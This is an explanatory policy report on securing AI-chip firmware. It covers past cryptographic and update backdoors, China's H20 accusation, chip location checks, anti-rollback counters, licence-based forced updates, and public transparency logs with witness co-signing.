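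Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating random numbers that the US government standardised in 2006. It used two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. From a secret state *s*, the generator output most of the first coordinate of *sQ* and used the first coordinate of *sP* as its next state. Anyone who knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* could try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, reconstruct *sQ*, and compute *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*. This would give them the next state, from which they could compute every later output.

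Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained this possibility in 2007. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard, and the US standards agency later withdrew it. The mathematics is certain, but nobody has publicly proved that the NSA held *d*, and Aarne and Petrie call the NSA's role speculation. A related case at the network company Juniper is better documented. In 2015 it disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced the *Q* in its version of the generator. The intruder's identity is unproven, but the case shows that someone else can take over this kind of weakness.

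Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012 mainly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, spread partly by posing as a Windows update. The attackers forged a Microsoft certificate without the company's cooperation or its private key. They exploited MD5, an old hash function for which it was possible to construct two different certificates with the same hash. Microsoft's automated licensing service signed one, which made the signature valid for the other as well, and the attackers used the second certificate to sign their code. Microsoft confirmed the forgery and revoked the certificates involved. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had created Flame, but neither government has confirmed this.

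The attack on the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS is the closest precedent for a targeted update. In March 2019 the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had put malicious code into ASUS's update program during the second half of 2018. The files carried genuine ASUS signatures and came from ASUS's own servers. More than 57,000 of Kaspersky's users had installed them, and Kaspersky estimated that the total might be over a million computers. The code compared each computer's network address with a built-in list and downloaded another program only if it found a match. Kaspersky recovered about 600 addresses from the samples, so if its larger estimate is right, the attackers targeted fewer than one in 1,600 of the computers they reached. Kaspersky linked the attack to a known hacking group, but no one has proved that a state ordered it.

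The ASUS files went undetected for months, although they were on a very large number of ordinary computers that security companies could examine. Far fewer outsiders can inspect the firmware of a data-centre GPU.

### China's accusation against the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a less powerful AI chip for the Chinese market. The US government had restricted sales of the chip in April and lifted the restriction about two weeks before the summons. The regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents. According to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), the regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information.

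Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* reports the two pieces of evidence the regulator offered. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that NVIDIA's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature". The regulator's statement identified no suspicious file, test result or affected computer.

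The claim about US lawmakers was accurate. Reuters had reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. But a proposal to add a function suggests that the function is not there yet, or at least that the proposal's supporters do not know of it. The second claim, even if true, is about what NVIDIA could build. Foster later said that NVIDIA's staff agreed the tracking measures were feasible, which is evidence only that NVIDIA could build them.

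NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Neither side published evidence that would let an outsider settle the matter. This would have been hard for NVIDIA, because proving that a function is absent would require the complete source code and a way to confirm that it matches the firmware on the chips.

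Suspicion alone had commercial effects. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reports that in the following weeks Chinese authorities sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. Beijing may have had other motives, such as helping Chinese chipmakers. But a buyer that depends on another state's signed updates can make the accusation at any time, and the maker cannot quickly disprove it.

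### NVIDIA's argument against kill switches

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors* statement, published soon after the summons, also argues that no chip should ever have a kill switch, even one for a good purpose. It compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. A built-in control creates a single point of failure, so an attacker who learns to operate it can disable every chip that has it. NVIDIA contrasts this with "defense in depth", which layers protections so that no single weakness is fatal, and cites Clipper as the historical lesson. Its GPUs also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where an unexpected shutdown could be dangerous.

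The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law adds that the same chips are sold to US agencies and allies, so an adversary who found a flaw in a compulsory mechanism could use it against them. This is a strong objection to a remote shut-off but a weaker one to a location ping, because an attacker who took over the ping would learn roughly where a chip was and would need another flaw to disable it.

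NVIDIA's argument also applies to its own update key, which is already a single point of control because anyone who can use it can replace the firmware on a whole family of chips. NVIDIA accepts this risk because the ability to repair security holes is very valuable. Since the chips already have central control, the relevant comparison is between different rules for using the key. CNAS makes a similar point about hardware controls in general by contrasting Clipper with the Secure Enclave, a security processor in Apple's phones and laptops that restricts which system software can run but also protects the user's data.

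### Is a location check a backdoor?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that NVIDIA's argument does not apply to the bill's location checks. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, makes this case most fully. It defines a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access to a system. It argues that a location ping would be documented, run on software the chip's owner controls, and locate the chip to within about 50 miles. The software could not slow the chip down or see its models and data. Companies would receive the results and alert the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The group also quotes NVIDIA's view that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors.

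This is a good answer if the check is a single program that the owner can inspect and remove. But a smuggler is also an owner, and could remove it too. To catch determined smugglers, a mandate would have to require the code to be in signed firmware, which no owner can edit.

Owners could still keep a weaker kind of control, the ability to refuse. Aarne and Petrie argue that flexHEG verification would be deliberate, so users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse an illegal demand. Similarly, the owner of a chip with signed location code could decline to answer a ping and accept the consequences. The ability to refuse protects the owner only if the firmware has no undocumented functions.

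Later updates are a harder problem for the reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund counts it as an advantage that a software update could add the ping without changing the hardware, but an update could also add some of the functions the group promises to exclude. Like NVIDIA's denial, the group's assurance that the ping could not affect a chip's operation covers only one release. The group's argument about privacy also shows how data can be put to new uses. The group points out that operators already track each GPU's power consumption, and that the pattern could reveal a company's AI training schedule.

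The bill's wording does not fill the gap either. It does not ban kill switches, although the group states that it does. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting usage data, to a later study. The Senate version also told officials to examine ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips. Decisions to adopt such measures would be public, but they would give the maker a lawful reason to develop code that the state could later secretly order it to use against other owners.

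Supporters of the bill can fairly answer that this danger exists without any mandate. NVIDIA already signs firmware for its GPUs and is subject to US law, so the state could obtain a signature by secret order today, and a location check gives it no new ability to do so.

However, the mandate would weaken the owner's defences. Today a cautious owner can keep old firmware and block all traffic from the GPU servers to the outside world. If regular pings became compulsory, a chip that sent none would look smuggled. The owner would have to let the chip exchange signed messages with an outside server, and these messages could carry both the hidden leak and the secret trigger described above. If the check also required recent firmware, the owner could no longer refuse updates.

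The bill's alternatives to pings, such as on-site inspections, would avoid much of this. The Action Fund points out that data centres without an outside connection could use them to comply. An owner who could choose inspections would not have to connect the chips or install new code, though a dormant function already in the firmware could still activate on a preset date. But the Secretary of Commerce would decide which of these methods to accept.

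## How do chips refuse old firmware, and how are owners made to install new firmware?

Secure boot alone does not stop an owner from going back to an earlier release, because the maker's signature on that release is still valid. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, a guide for the company's car computers, gives this as the reason a chip must also check a release's version. Attackers exploit devices that skip this check. *Firmware Update Rollbacks Allowed*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how the hacking group BlackTech downgraded firmware to a version with known flaws and used those flaws to alter the running code.

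Under a mandate, the person with a reason to downgrade may be the chip's owner, who may want to escape a new restriction.

### From minimum version 5 to 6

Anti-rollback protection makes a chip refuse any release whose security version number is lower than a minimum stored on the chip. The maker increases the number in new releases when it wants to retire older ones, for example after repairing a serious flaw. The maker's signature covers the number as well as the code, so an owner cannot edit the number.

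CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes how Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, refuses old firmware. Caliptra stores the lowest security version number it will accept in one-time fuses, which the chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back. A chip with a minimum of 5 can run a release numbered 5 but not one numbered 4.

1. The maker repairs a flaw and signs a new release numbered 6.
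2. The owner installs it and restarts the chip.
3. Code in read-only memory checks the signature and then compares the release's 6 with the stored 5. Since 6 is not lower, the release may run.
4. The chip burns one more fuse, which raises the minimum to 6.
5. The owner later tries to reinstall the old release. Its signature is valid, but 5 is lower than 6, so the chip refuses to run it.

The counter represents 5 as five burned fuses and 6 as six. Ordinary binary would not work, because going from 5 (101) to 6 (110) changes the last digit from 1 back to 0, and a burned fuse can't be restored. Counting burned fuses also makes a power cut harmless, because an interrupted burn can't lower the minimum and the chip tries again at the next start. Only code in read-only memory can burn these fuses, so an attacker who takes over the running firmware cannot raise the minimum.

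A chip rarely has enough fuses to give every component its own counter. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes how Jetson, the company's range of small computers for robots and other devices, handles this. The fuses store the minimum version of one configuration file, and that file lists the minimum versions of later components. In NVIDIA's example, a user installs version 3 of a start-up program and then tries to load version 1. At the next start, the device detects the mismatch and stops.

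### When the minimum rises

MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections* compares two ways to decide when a chip raises the minimum firmware version it accepts. The chip can raise it automatically once a new release has started successfully. This leaves attackers no time to downgrade, but the owner cannot go back if the release is faulty. Or the chip can wait for a signed message from a management service confirming that the release works. This lets the owner try the release first, but the old flaws remain usable until the message arrives, and an attacker may be able to block the message.

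Caliptra uses the automatic method for its core firmware. For some other components, a release can carry its own version number and a lower minimum version. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a release numbered 10 with a minimum of 7, which lets the owner go back to versions 7 to 9.

Some designs let the user decide whether to raise the minimum firmware version. oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of a programming standard that Intel started, lets a user install a release and then make its number the new minimum. On Jetson devices, the fuse-stored minimum for the configuration file does not rise until someone burns an opt-in fuse. This suits an owner who wants protection from hackers. It would do little for a regulator, since an owner who wanted to be able to return to old firmware would not raise the minimum.

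The 2017 draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US standards agency NIST, has a similar gap if applied to a mandate. It requires update mechanisms to be able to prevent unauthorised returns to versions with security weaknesses, but it also allows an administrator who is physically at the machine to install an earlier version. That exception is sensible if the threat is malware arriving over a network, but under a mandate the administrator may be the one evading the rule.

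A mandate would have to specify what protection it needs against firmware downgrades, because some NVIDIA data-centre systems allow them. NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* tells owners of DGX H100 servers how to set a "ForceUpdate" flag and install older firmware, and the 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* still lists the procedure. The flag is a setting on the server's management controller, so it would not necessarily override a minimum firmware version stored in the GPU itself.

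A failed downgrade doesn't prove that a chip has a version counter either. On the newer DGX B200, owners can't return the retimers (small chips that clean up signals between components) to an earlier firmware bundle. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* attributes this to a design limitation and notes that both bundles contain the same version of the retimer firmware.

### Bad releases and full counters

If a faulty release has already raised the minimum, the chip cannot lower it, so the repair has to come in a new release whose number is at least as high. MITRE points out that a maker can renumber old code and distribute it again. In the example above, if release 6 is faulty, the maker can sign the code of release 5 as number 7. The owner has the same code but cannot sign it under a new number without the update key.

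Anti-rollback protection limits the owner's choice of firmware but not the maker's. A maker under orders from the issuing state could bring back an old flaw by signing the flawed code under a higher version number.

Many organisations want to be able to return to earlier firmware after an update. PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals* quotes NIST guidance that an update to a connected device may accidentally disrupt critical applications. For a data centre in the middle of a long training run, a bad update that can't be reversed could be expensive, and the owner would depend on the maker to produce a replacement quickly.

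A fuse counter can also run out. The fuse-stored minimum on a Jetson device can rise 128 times, and Caliptra's main counters also have 128 bits. If the maker raised the minimum every month, 128 steps would last 10 years and 8 months, which is longer than most AI chips stay in service, but 32 steps would last only 2 years and 8 months. In CHIPS Alliance's sample configuration, individual components get eight steps, which would last two years if the maker used one each quarter.

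Once the counter is full, the chip still works and still rejects firmware numbered below the maximum. But every later release has to carry that same maximum number, so the maker can no longer make the chip refuse any of them. Makers can save steps by raising the minimum only to block firmware with serious flaws. A regulator that wanted every rule change to be irreversible would use up the steps faster.

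Caliptra also has a fuse, meant for development and manufacturing, that turns off the anti-rollback check. CHIPS Alliance warns against burning it on a chip in normal use and recommends that the start-up code enforce this. A regulator relying on anti-rollback protection would want the attestation report to include the fuse's state as well as the firmware hash.

### The same lock on good and bad firmware

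The chip compares two integers. It has no information about whether release 6 is safer or fairer to the owner than release 5, or even whether the release matches the maker's description.

This is useful to a regulator because an owner who has installed a repaired location check can't go back to the version that was easy to fool, and an owner who has installed a limit on training can't go back to the release without one. But if release 6 also contains hidden surveillance, an owner who discovers it can't go back either. The chip will not run the older firmware, even if the owner still has a copy with a valid signature.

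The owner can then only block the chip's outside connections, stop using the chip, or wait for the maker to remove the surveillance. Selling the chip would leave the buyer with the same problem, because a new owner inherits the stored minimum firmware version, as CHIPS Alliance notes for Caliptra.

A trial period would give owners some protection by letting them examine a release before the minimum version rose, but they could also go back to the old rules during that time. A longer trial would give them more time to do either. Owners would still miss a surveillance function that stayed dormant until the trial ended.

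### Making owners install the new release

A chip checks a release's number only when it loads that release. If the owner never installs release 6, the chip never raises its minimum and can run release 5 indefinitely.

According to NIST's draft, the owner normally gives permission to install an update. To force an update, a mandate has to remove the owner's power to refuse. Petrie and Aarne propose doing this through operating licences that specify a minimum firmware version. In their companion report on international security, Aarne and Petrie propose update lifetimes, after which installed firmware expires.

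#### Licences that name a minimum version

The operating licences described earlier control how much or how long a chip can work. If they also specify a minimum firmware version, they can control which firmware the chip runs. With three-month licences, an update from release 5 to release 6 could go as follows.

1. The chip is running release 5 under a licence that names 5 as the minimum.
2. The maker publishes release 6, and the licensing body names 6 as the minimum in every licence it issues from then on.
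3. The owner can continue to use release 5 until the old licence expires.
4. The owner now needs a new licence, but a chip still running release 5 stops working under it. Installing release 6 makes the chip usable again.

If the owner renewed on 1 January and release 6 came out the next day, the owner could ignore it for almost three months, until 1 April. If it came out on 31 March, the owner would have one day. With renewal dates spread evenly over the period, the average delay would be about six and a half weeks. If a licensing body gave owners a month to test each release before requiring it, delays would be a month longer, with a maximum of four months.

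Shorter licences reduce the delay but increase the work. If each chip needs its own licence, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 400,000 licences a year at three months each and 5.2 million at one week each. Software could handle most of this work, but if the process failed, a chip with a shorter licence would stop sooner.

The licences can arrive by any channel, so the chips need no internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending frequent licences through a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction. This would close one route for the hidden leaks described earlier, though a secret trigger could still come in with a licence. The diode would also rule out licences issued in response to a random number sent by the chip, so the chip would need another way to reject used licences, such as storing the serial number of the last one.

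Petrie and Aarne warn that if a chip measures the time limit by counting its working cycles instead of using a clock, an owner could leave it idle and save the remaining permission for later. A licence for three months of work under the old rules might then still be usable a year after the rules changed. Regular usage reports could reduce this risk.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimates that existing AI chips could support basic licensing within a year if they already have secure boot, anti-rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also propose periodic authorisation, issued by the company that provides the computing power. They accept that firmware controls will not be perfectly secure and expect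 them to improve as the underlying hardware does.

#### Firmware that expires

An update lifetime puts the time limit in the firmware itself. Each signed release is valid for a set period, measured by a clock on the device. If the owner has not installed a successor when the period ends, the device locks down or falls back to a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of permitted uses. The parties to an agreement could also let some of them extend a lifetime if they cannot agree on a successor.

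Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example of a firmware lifetime, but suggest about one month for the first flexHEG firmware so that bug fixes reach every device quickly. Later releases could last longer as the code became more reliable, or expire sooner if AI advanced so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

A firmware lifetime lets owners put off an update for the same maximum time as a licence of equal length, but it is simpler to administer. One new release can serve every chip of the same model, whereas licences may have to go to each chip separately. A release normally expires for everyone who has it, while a licensing body can refuse one customer and renew the others. A lifetime therefore gives less power over individual owners, unless the maker signs a targeted update with a shorter lifetime.

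### When one state waits for another

A delay of a few months may be tolerable for a domestic rule. It is more serious in an agreement between rivals, because the side that updates last may gain an advantage.

Suppose states A and B agree on release 6, which limits the size of training runs. A installs it at once, and its chips raise their minimum version to 6. B keeps release 5 until its three-month licences expire. During that time B can train models above the limit, while A cannot return to the old firmware. At the rate used earlier for the EU threshold, 10,000 H100s, far fewer than a major state would have, could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or three times the threshold.

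Aarne and Petrie point out this danger in agreements that rely on attestation and threats of retaliation instead of forced updates. Without anti-rollback protection, a state could attest that it had installed the new release and then secretly go back to the old one. With the protection, a state could delay its own update until the others could no longer go back. If both sides expect this, both have a reason to wait and might not update until their deadlines.

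Expiring licences or lifetimes limit the advantage of updating late but do not remove it. One possible remedy is to have owners install new firmware before its rule takes effect. Release 6 could come out on 1 January but leave the training limit switched off until 1 April, when the last three-month licence for release 5 runs out. A state that updated in January would then follow the old rule for just as long as one that waited until March. This would delay the new rule by three months for everyone. It would also require reliable clocks, and it would not help against a state that has physically broken the controls on its own chips.

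### Why voluntary updates can be enough

Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if the chip only has to attest how it has been used. The attestation identifies which set of rules the chip checked. A chip running release 5 can accurately report that it complied with that release's rules, and the recipient can decide whether to accept that. For example, a cloud customer could require proof based on release 6 and switch providers if refused.

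Enforcement is different because the chip has to apply a rule even when its owner objects. An owner who does not want the limit in release 6 can stay on release 5, which has no code to enforce that limit. A mandate to update therefore needs a licence or firmware lifetime that expires, so that release 5 eventually stops working.

Attestation also gives a regulator little information about chips that never report. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a state that claims to have lost chips in transit when it has moved them to a secret data centre. If updates were voluntary, those chips could keep running old firmware for years, whereas three-month licences would stop them within three months unless someone obtained renewals or defeated the control. This is a strong practical argument for enforcement in a treaty between rivals. It is weaker for an export rule under which the regulator only needs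 to know which customers can account for their chips, because a missing report is already a reason to investigate.

### The power to let chips stop

Every method of forcing an update relies on the threat of stopping the chip, so whoever controls the method can also stop the chip for other reasons. The licensing body can refuse to renew a licence, or it can require a minimum version that the maker has not given to a particular customer. If firmware expires, withholding the next release stops the chip rather than just leaving it without fixes.

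The fuse counter is harder to misuse on its own. Under CHIPS Alliance's specification, for components whose releases carry a separate minimum, a release can't set a minimum above its own number, so a valid release can't lock itself out. But MITRE warns that an attacker who could forge increases to the counter might make a device unusable. Such an attacker could raise the minimum above every existing release.

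The length of a licence limits how long an owner can ignore a new rule and how long the owner can keep using the chips after being cut off. With three-month licences, both periods are at most three months. With weekly licences, the regulator can enforce a change within a week, but a cyberattack on the licensing body or a political decision to withhold renewals could stop every chip just as quickly.

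Owners could protect themselves by renewing early. An owner who renewed a three-month licence every month would always have at least two months left to negotiate, go to court or find other chips, but could also ignore any new release for at least two months.

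## Can a public log expose a secret firmware update?

Expiring licences and anti-rollback protection push owners to install the newest release the maker has signed. If that release is a targeted update, one customer may unknowingly be running firmware that nobody else has. A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which every firmware release must appear. It can make the existence of a harmful release very hard to hide, but it can't stop the maker from signing one.

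The best-known public logs cover website certificates, the signed statements that browsers use to check which key belongs to a site such as google.com. Hundreds of companies can issue certificates, and any of them could issue a false one. Under Certificate Transparency, issuers put certificates in public logs, where the owner of google.com can look for any it never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data.

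### How the log works

If a public log stores firmware hashes in a Merkle tree, an owner can quickly check that it includes a particular release and, later, that nobody has deleted an entry. With a plain list of hashes, the owner would have to download the whole list for each check.

Take a log with four releases, *R*1 to *R*4. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data. The log's operator first hashes each entry to make a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs until one hash, the root, is left:

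- *h*1 = H(0 ‖ *R*1), and likewise for *h*2, *h*3 and *h*4
- *h*12 = H(1 ‖ *h*1 ‖ *h*2) and *h*34 = H(1 ‖ *h*3 ‖ *h*4)
- root = H(1 ‖ *h*12 ‖ *h*34)

The 0 or 1 at the front distinguishes leaves from the hashes above them. Without it, an attacker could pass off a pair of joined hashes as a firmware entry. Any change to *R*3 changes *h*3, *h*34 and the root.

The operator then publishes a signed tree head. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) describes a log for Debian operating system updates whose signed tree head contains the root, the number of entries, the time, the log's identity and the operator's signature.

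An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the tree. The proof for *R*3 consists of two hashes, *h*4 and *h*12. The checker computes *h*3 from the release, combines it with *h*4 to get *h*34, combines *h*12 with *h*34, and compares the result with the signed root. Doubling the number of entries in the log adds one hash to the proof. With 1,048,576 entries (2^20), a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. If a maker published 1,000 releases over a decade, a proof would need 10 hashes, or 320 bytes.

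A consistency proof shows that nobody has changed or removed old entries. Suppose the log grows from four releases to seven. The new root is H(1 ‖ old root ‖ *h*567), where *h*567 covers the three additions, so anyone who kept the old root needs only one more hash to check the new one. Growing from three entries to seven takes four hashes, because three entries do not fill a complete half of the tree. The limit that Laurie and colleagues give works out to at most 21 hashes for a log of about a million entries.

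### Split views

Both proofs are checked against a tree head, so they are useless if the tree head is part of a deception. In a split-view attack, the log's operator shows one history to a target and another to everyone else.

Suppose the log has 1,000 entries, and a state orders the chipmaker and the log's operator to help it attack one data centre. The operator creates two versions of entry 1,001, a malicious release for the target and an ordinary one for everyone else, and signs a tree head for each. The target's chips receive a valid inclusion proof, and later consistency proofs also succeed as long as the operator keeps adding to the false branch. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

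Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries and different roots would prove the fraud, but only to someone who has both. An isolated chip never has both, because every message reaches it through a server and a network, and it has no independent way to find out which tree head other data centres received.

The chip's owner could check whether other customers see the same log, and "gossip" protocols automate such comparisons. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017), in *Contour*, explain that this works badly for software because an attacker who controls the network can block the messages until the device stops sending them, and the malicious update can switch off the program that makes the comparison. Contour instead records a fingerprint of each batch of releases in the Bitcoin blockchain, which is very costly to fork. They estimated that this would cost under $17 a day for all of Debian.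 A chip using this method would need a reliable supply of Bitcoin data.

A simpler remedy is to have independent witnesses check and co-sign the log's state. Each witness remembers the last tree head it signed and requires a consistency proof before signing the next, so an honest witness never signs both branches of a forked log. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed collecting these signatures before a user accepts any statement. Its prototype gathered signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds and combined them into a single signature of about 100 bytes.

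If a chip requires co-signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses, two conflicting tree heads need 2*k* signatures between them, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both. If the chip requires seven of ten, an attacker would have to corrupt or coerce at least four witnesses. If it requires only three, the attacker might not need to corrupt any, because the operator could show the false branch to three honest witnesses and the true one to the other seven. Comparing all ten witnesses' records would reveal the split, but possibly too late. Sigsum (2022), an open-source logging project, similarly notes that a single co-signature rules out only a split view that the witness itself has seen.

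Ten witnesses in one country would also give little protection against that country's government, which might be able to send all of them the same secret order. For foreign buyers to trust the log, a mandate would need to require witnesses in several jurisdictions, including some the issuing state cannot easily pressure.

Transparency.dev, a site run by a Google team that develops such logs, points out that a witness for a firmware log can't tell whether an entry is legitimate. Someone else has to read the entries to judge that.

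### Auditing afterwards

The easiest way to use a log is to leave the chip as it is and have people check the log later. The H100's attestation report already contains hashes of the chip's firmware, and NVIDIA publishes signed lists of the expected hashes through a public service, which the IETF, the internet standards body, describes on its wiki. A customer who downloads a list has no proof that other customers get the same one. If NVIDIA put the lists in a witnessed log, customers would have that proof.

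If a chip reported a hash that was missing from the log, its owner would have strong evidence of a secret release, because the chip signs its report. But the firmware would already have run, and it might have leaked information or shut down the data centre before anyone compared the hashes. If it had also raised the chip's minimum version, the owner couldn't return to the previous release.

Auditing therefore works mainly by deterrence. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn consider after-the-fact checks most effective when someone can punish the offender. A chipmaker could lose most of its foreign customers if someone proved it had made even one secret update. But a government planning to disable a rival's data centres at the start of a war might not care if the rival found the evidence a day later.

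### Refusing firmware that is not in the log

A chip could instead require proof that a release has been logged before running it. An update based on the design of Sigsum, whose log records signed hashes, would work as follows.

1. The maker signs the new release and sends its hash and signature to the log.
2. The operator adds the entry and signs a new tree head.
3. Witnesses check that the new tree is consistent with the old one, and co-sign the tree head.
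4. The maker ships the firmware together with the inclusion proof and the co-signed tree head.
5. The chip checks the maker's signature, recomputes the root from the firmware's hash and the inclusion proof, and checks the signatures on the tree head.
6. If anything is missing or wrong, the chip does not run the release.

The proof comes with the file, so the chip needs no internet connection. Witnesses in Sigsum's design check for new tree heads at least once a minute, and the whole process takes up to about ten minutes. That delay hardly matters for firmware that takes weeks to write and test, though it would be too long for some other uses.

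Syta and colleagues explain that an attacker who steals the update key must either control enough witnesses as well or submit the release to an honest witness and risk exposure. A state that orders the maker to sign faces the same choice. Sigsum's threat model compares its attacker to the FBI in the 2016 dispute with Apple.

This is a big improvement on auditing, but it prevents only secrecy. The chip will still run a release that the maker has logged, even if it is harmful or nobody has examined it.

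Hof and Carle describe an attack that exploits this gap. The attacker logs a malicious version 1.2.1 and a clean version 1.3.0 at almost the same time, then offers 1.2.1 only to the victim. Everyone else updates straight to 1.3.0. Anyone can see the malicious version in the log, but it looks like a release that the maker quickly replaced. As a defence, Hof and Carle propose publishing releases on a fixed schedule or raising an alarm when two come close together. For AI chips, each log entry would also have to name the chip models it is for, or a release for one customer could pass as firmware for an obscure product. Emergency repairs would break the schedule, so the maker would need to explain each one publicly.

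### What the chip needs

On the user's side, Sigsum adds a proof of logging to the signature and a "trust policy" to the stored public key, according to a talk at FOSDEM (2025), a conference for open-source developers. For a chip, the policy would consist of the log's public key, the witnesses' public keys and the number of co-signatures required.

The whole proof would take only about 1.2 kilobytes, with 20 hashes for the inclusion proof and seven witness signatures of 64 bytes each. The requirements for the root of trust are harder to meet.

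The root of trust has to make the log check itself, or pass it to code that nobody can replace without a witnessed proof. If the read-only code checks only the maker's signature and leaves the log check to a later, replaceable stage, the maker could sign a version of that stage without the check, and the chip would run it. A firmware update could add log checking to today's chips, but another signed update could remove it. Reliable enforcement has to be designed into the start-up code before the chip is made, and no AI chip on the market is publicly known to have such code.

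The rule also has to cover every processor on the chip and every other way to change its behaviour, such as the H100's interface for changing settings. Otherwise the maker or the state might switch on a hidden function without adding anything to the log. Debugging modes that skip the signature check would also bypass the rule.

Keys are the most awkward part, because a chip may outlast the organisations whose keys it stores. In the third quarter of 2026, Google replaced its log for Android modules with one that had a different signature scheme and a new key, and made the old log, also from 2026, read-only. A chip with the old key in read-only memory could not have accepted any more updates. But if the maker alone can replace the keys, it can replace the witnesses with ones it controls. One compromise is to let a chip accept a new list of witnesses only if most of the current ones have signed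 it and the change is recorded in the log.

The supply of reliable witnesses is a problem too. transparency.dev runs test witnesses but is still preparing its production witness. If a mandate required co-signatures before enough reliable witnesses existed, chips could go without security fixes.

### Logs in use

Certificate Transparency has the clearest record of catching misconduct. In September 2015, Google found an unrequested certificate for google.com in the logs. Thawte, a subsidiary of the security company Symantec, had issued it. Google later required Symantec to log all its certificates. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits Certificate Transparency with greatly reducing improper certificates.

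A later case shows that unauthorized entries can go unnoticed when nobody reads the log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025. Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring had failed. An AI chipmaker's customers could miss a secret firmware update in the same way if each assumed that another was checking the log.

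Logs for software are newer, and there seems to be no public case of one exposing a malicious release. They may have deterred some, but deterred releases can't be counted. Hof and Carle came closest to a test when they replayed more than 3,000 Debian updates spanning two years through their system. They found many irregularities, which they describe as bugs.

The systems differ most in what happens when an entry is missing:

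| Log | What it records | Who checks | Effect of a missing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Website certificates | Browsers and website owners | Major browsers reject the certificate |
| Google's Pixel log | Hashes of phone system images | Phone owners, by hand | A warning to an owner who checks |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute log | Software for Apple's AI servers | Users' devices, automatically | The device sends no data to the server |
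| Sigstore | Signatures on open-source software | Users' programs | Depends on the program |
| Sigsum | Signed hashes of any file | Users' programs, offline | The program should reject the file |
| Microsoft's Signing Transparency | Signed releases of four cloud services | Customers and auditors | Depends on the customer |

Certificate Transparency is less strict than a chip that demands an inclusion proof, because browsers can accept a signed timestamp, which is a log's promise to the issuer that it will add the certificate. Syta and colleagues calculated that an attacker could defeat the system with keys stolen from one issuer and two logs.

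Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* covers system images for Pixel 6 and newer phones. Each log entry contains the build's name and a hash of the data used to verify it at start-up. In the basic check, the owner connects the phone to a computer, reads out both values and looks for them in the log. A malicious operating system could report the values of a genuine image, and Google offers a fuller procedure for people who want more certainty. An AI chip could be checked more reliably, because its attestation report relies on code that runs before the replaceable firmware.

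In 2026 Google extended logging to its Android apps and some system modules. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* promises a log entry for every production app released after 1 May and says that any attempt to deploy a "one-off" version will be detectable. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post by davek about the same project, lists secret legal orders for a targeted update among the reasons for the project and argues that full logging makes covert distribution infeasible. That claim is too strong for a system in which an owner has to run the check, because a one-off version could still reach someone who never does.

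Apple's system for running AI models on its own servers comes closest to enforcement on an AI chip. A user's device will send data only to a server that attests to running publicly listed software, according to Apple's announcement, quoted by 9to5Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists "non-targetability" as a design requirement, meaning that an attacker should not be able to single out particular users. Because the user's device makes the check, a server with unlisted software could still start up, but it would get no data. The check also depends on the device's software, which Apple also writes.

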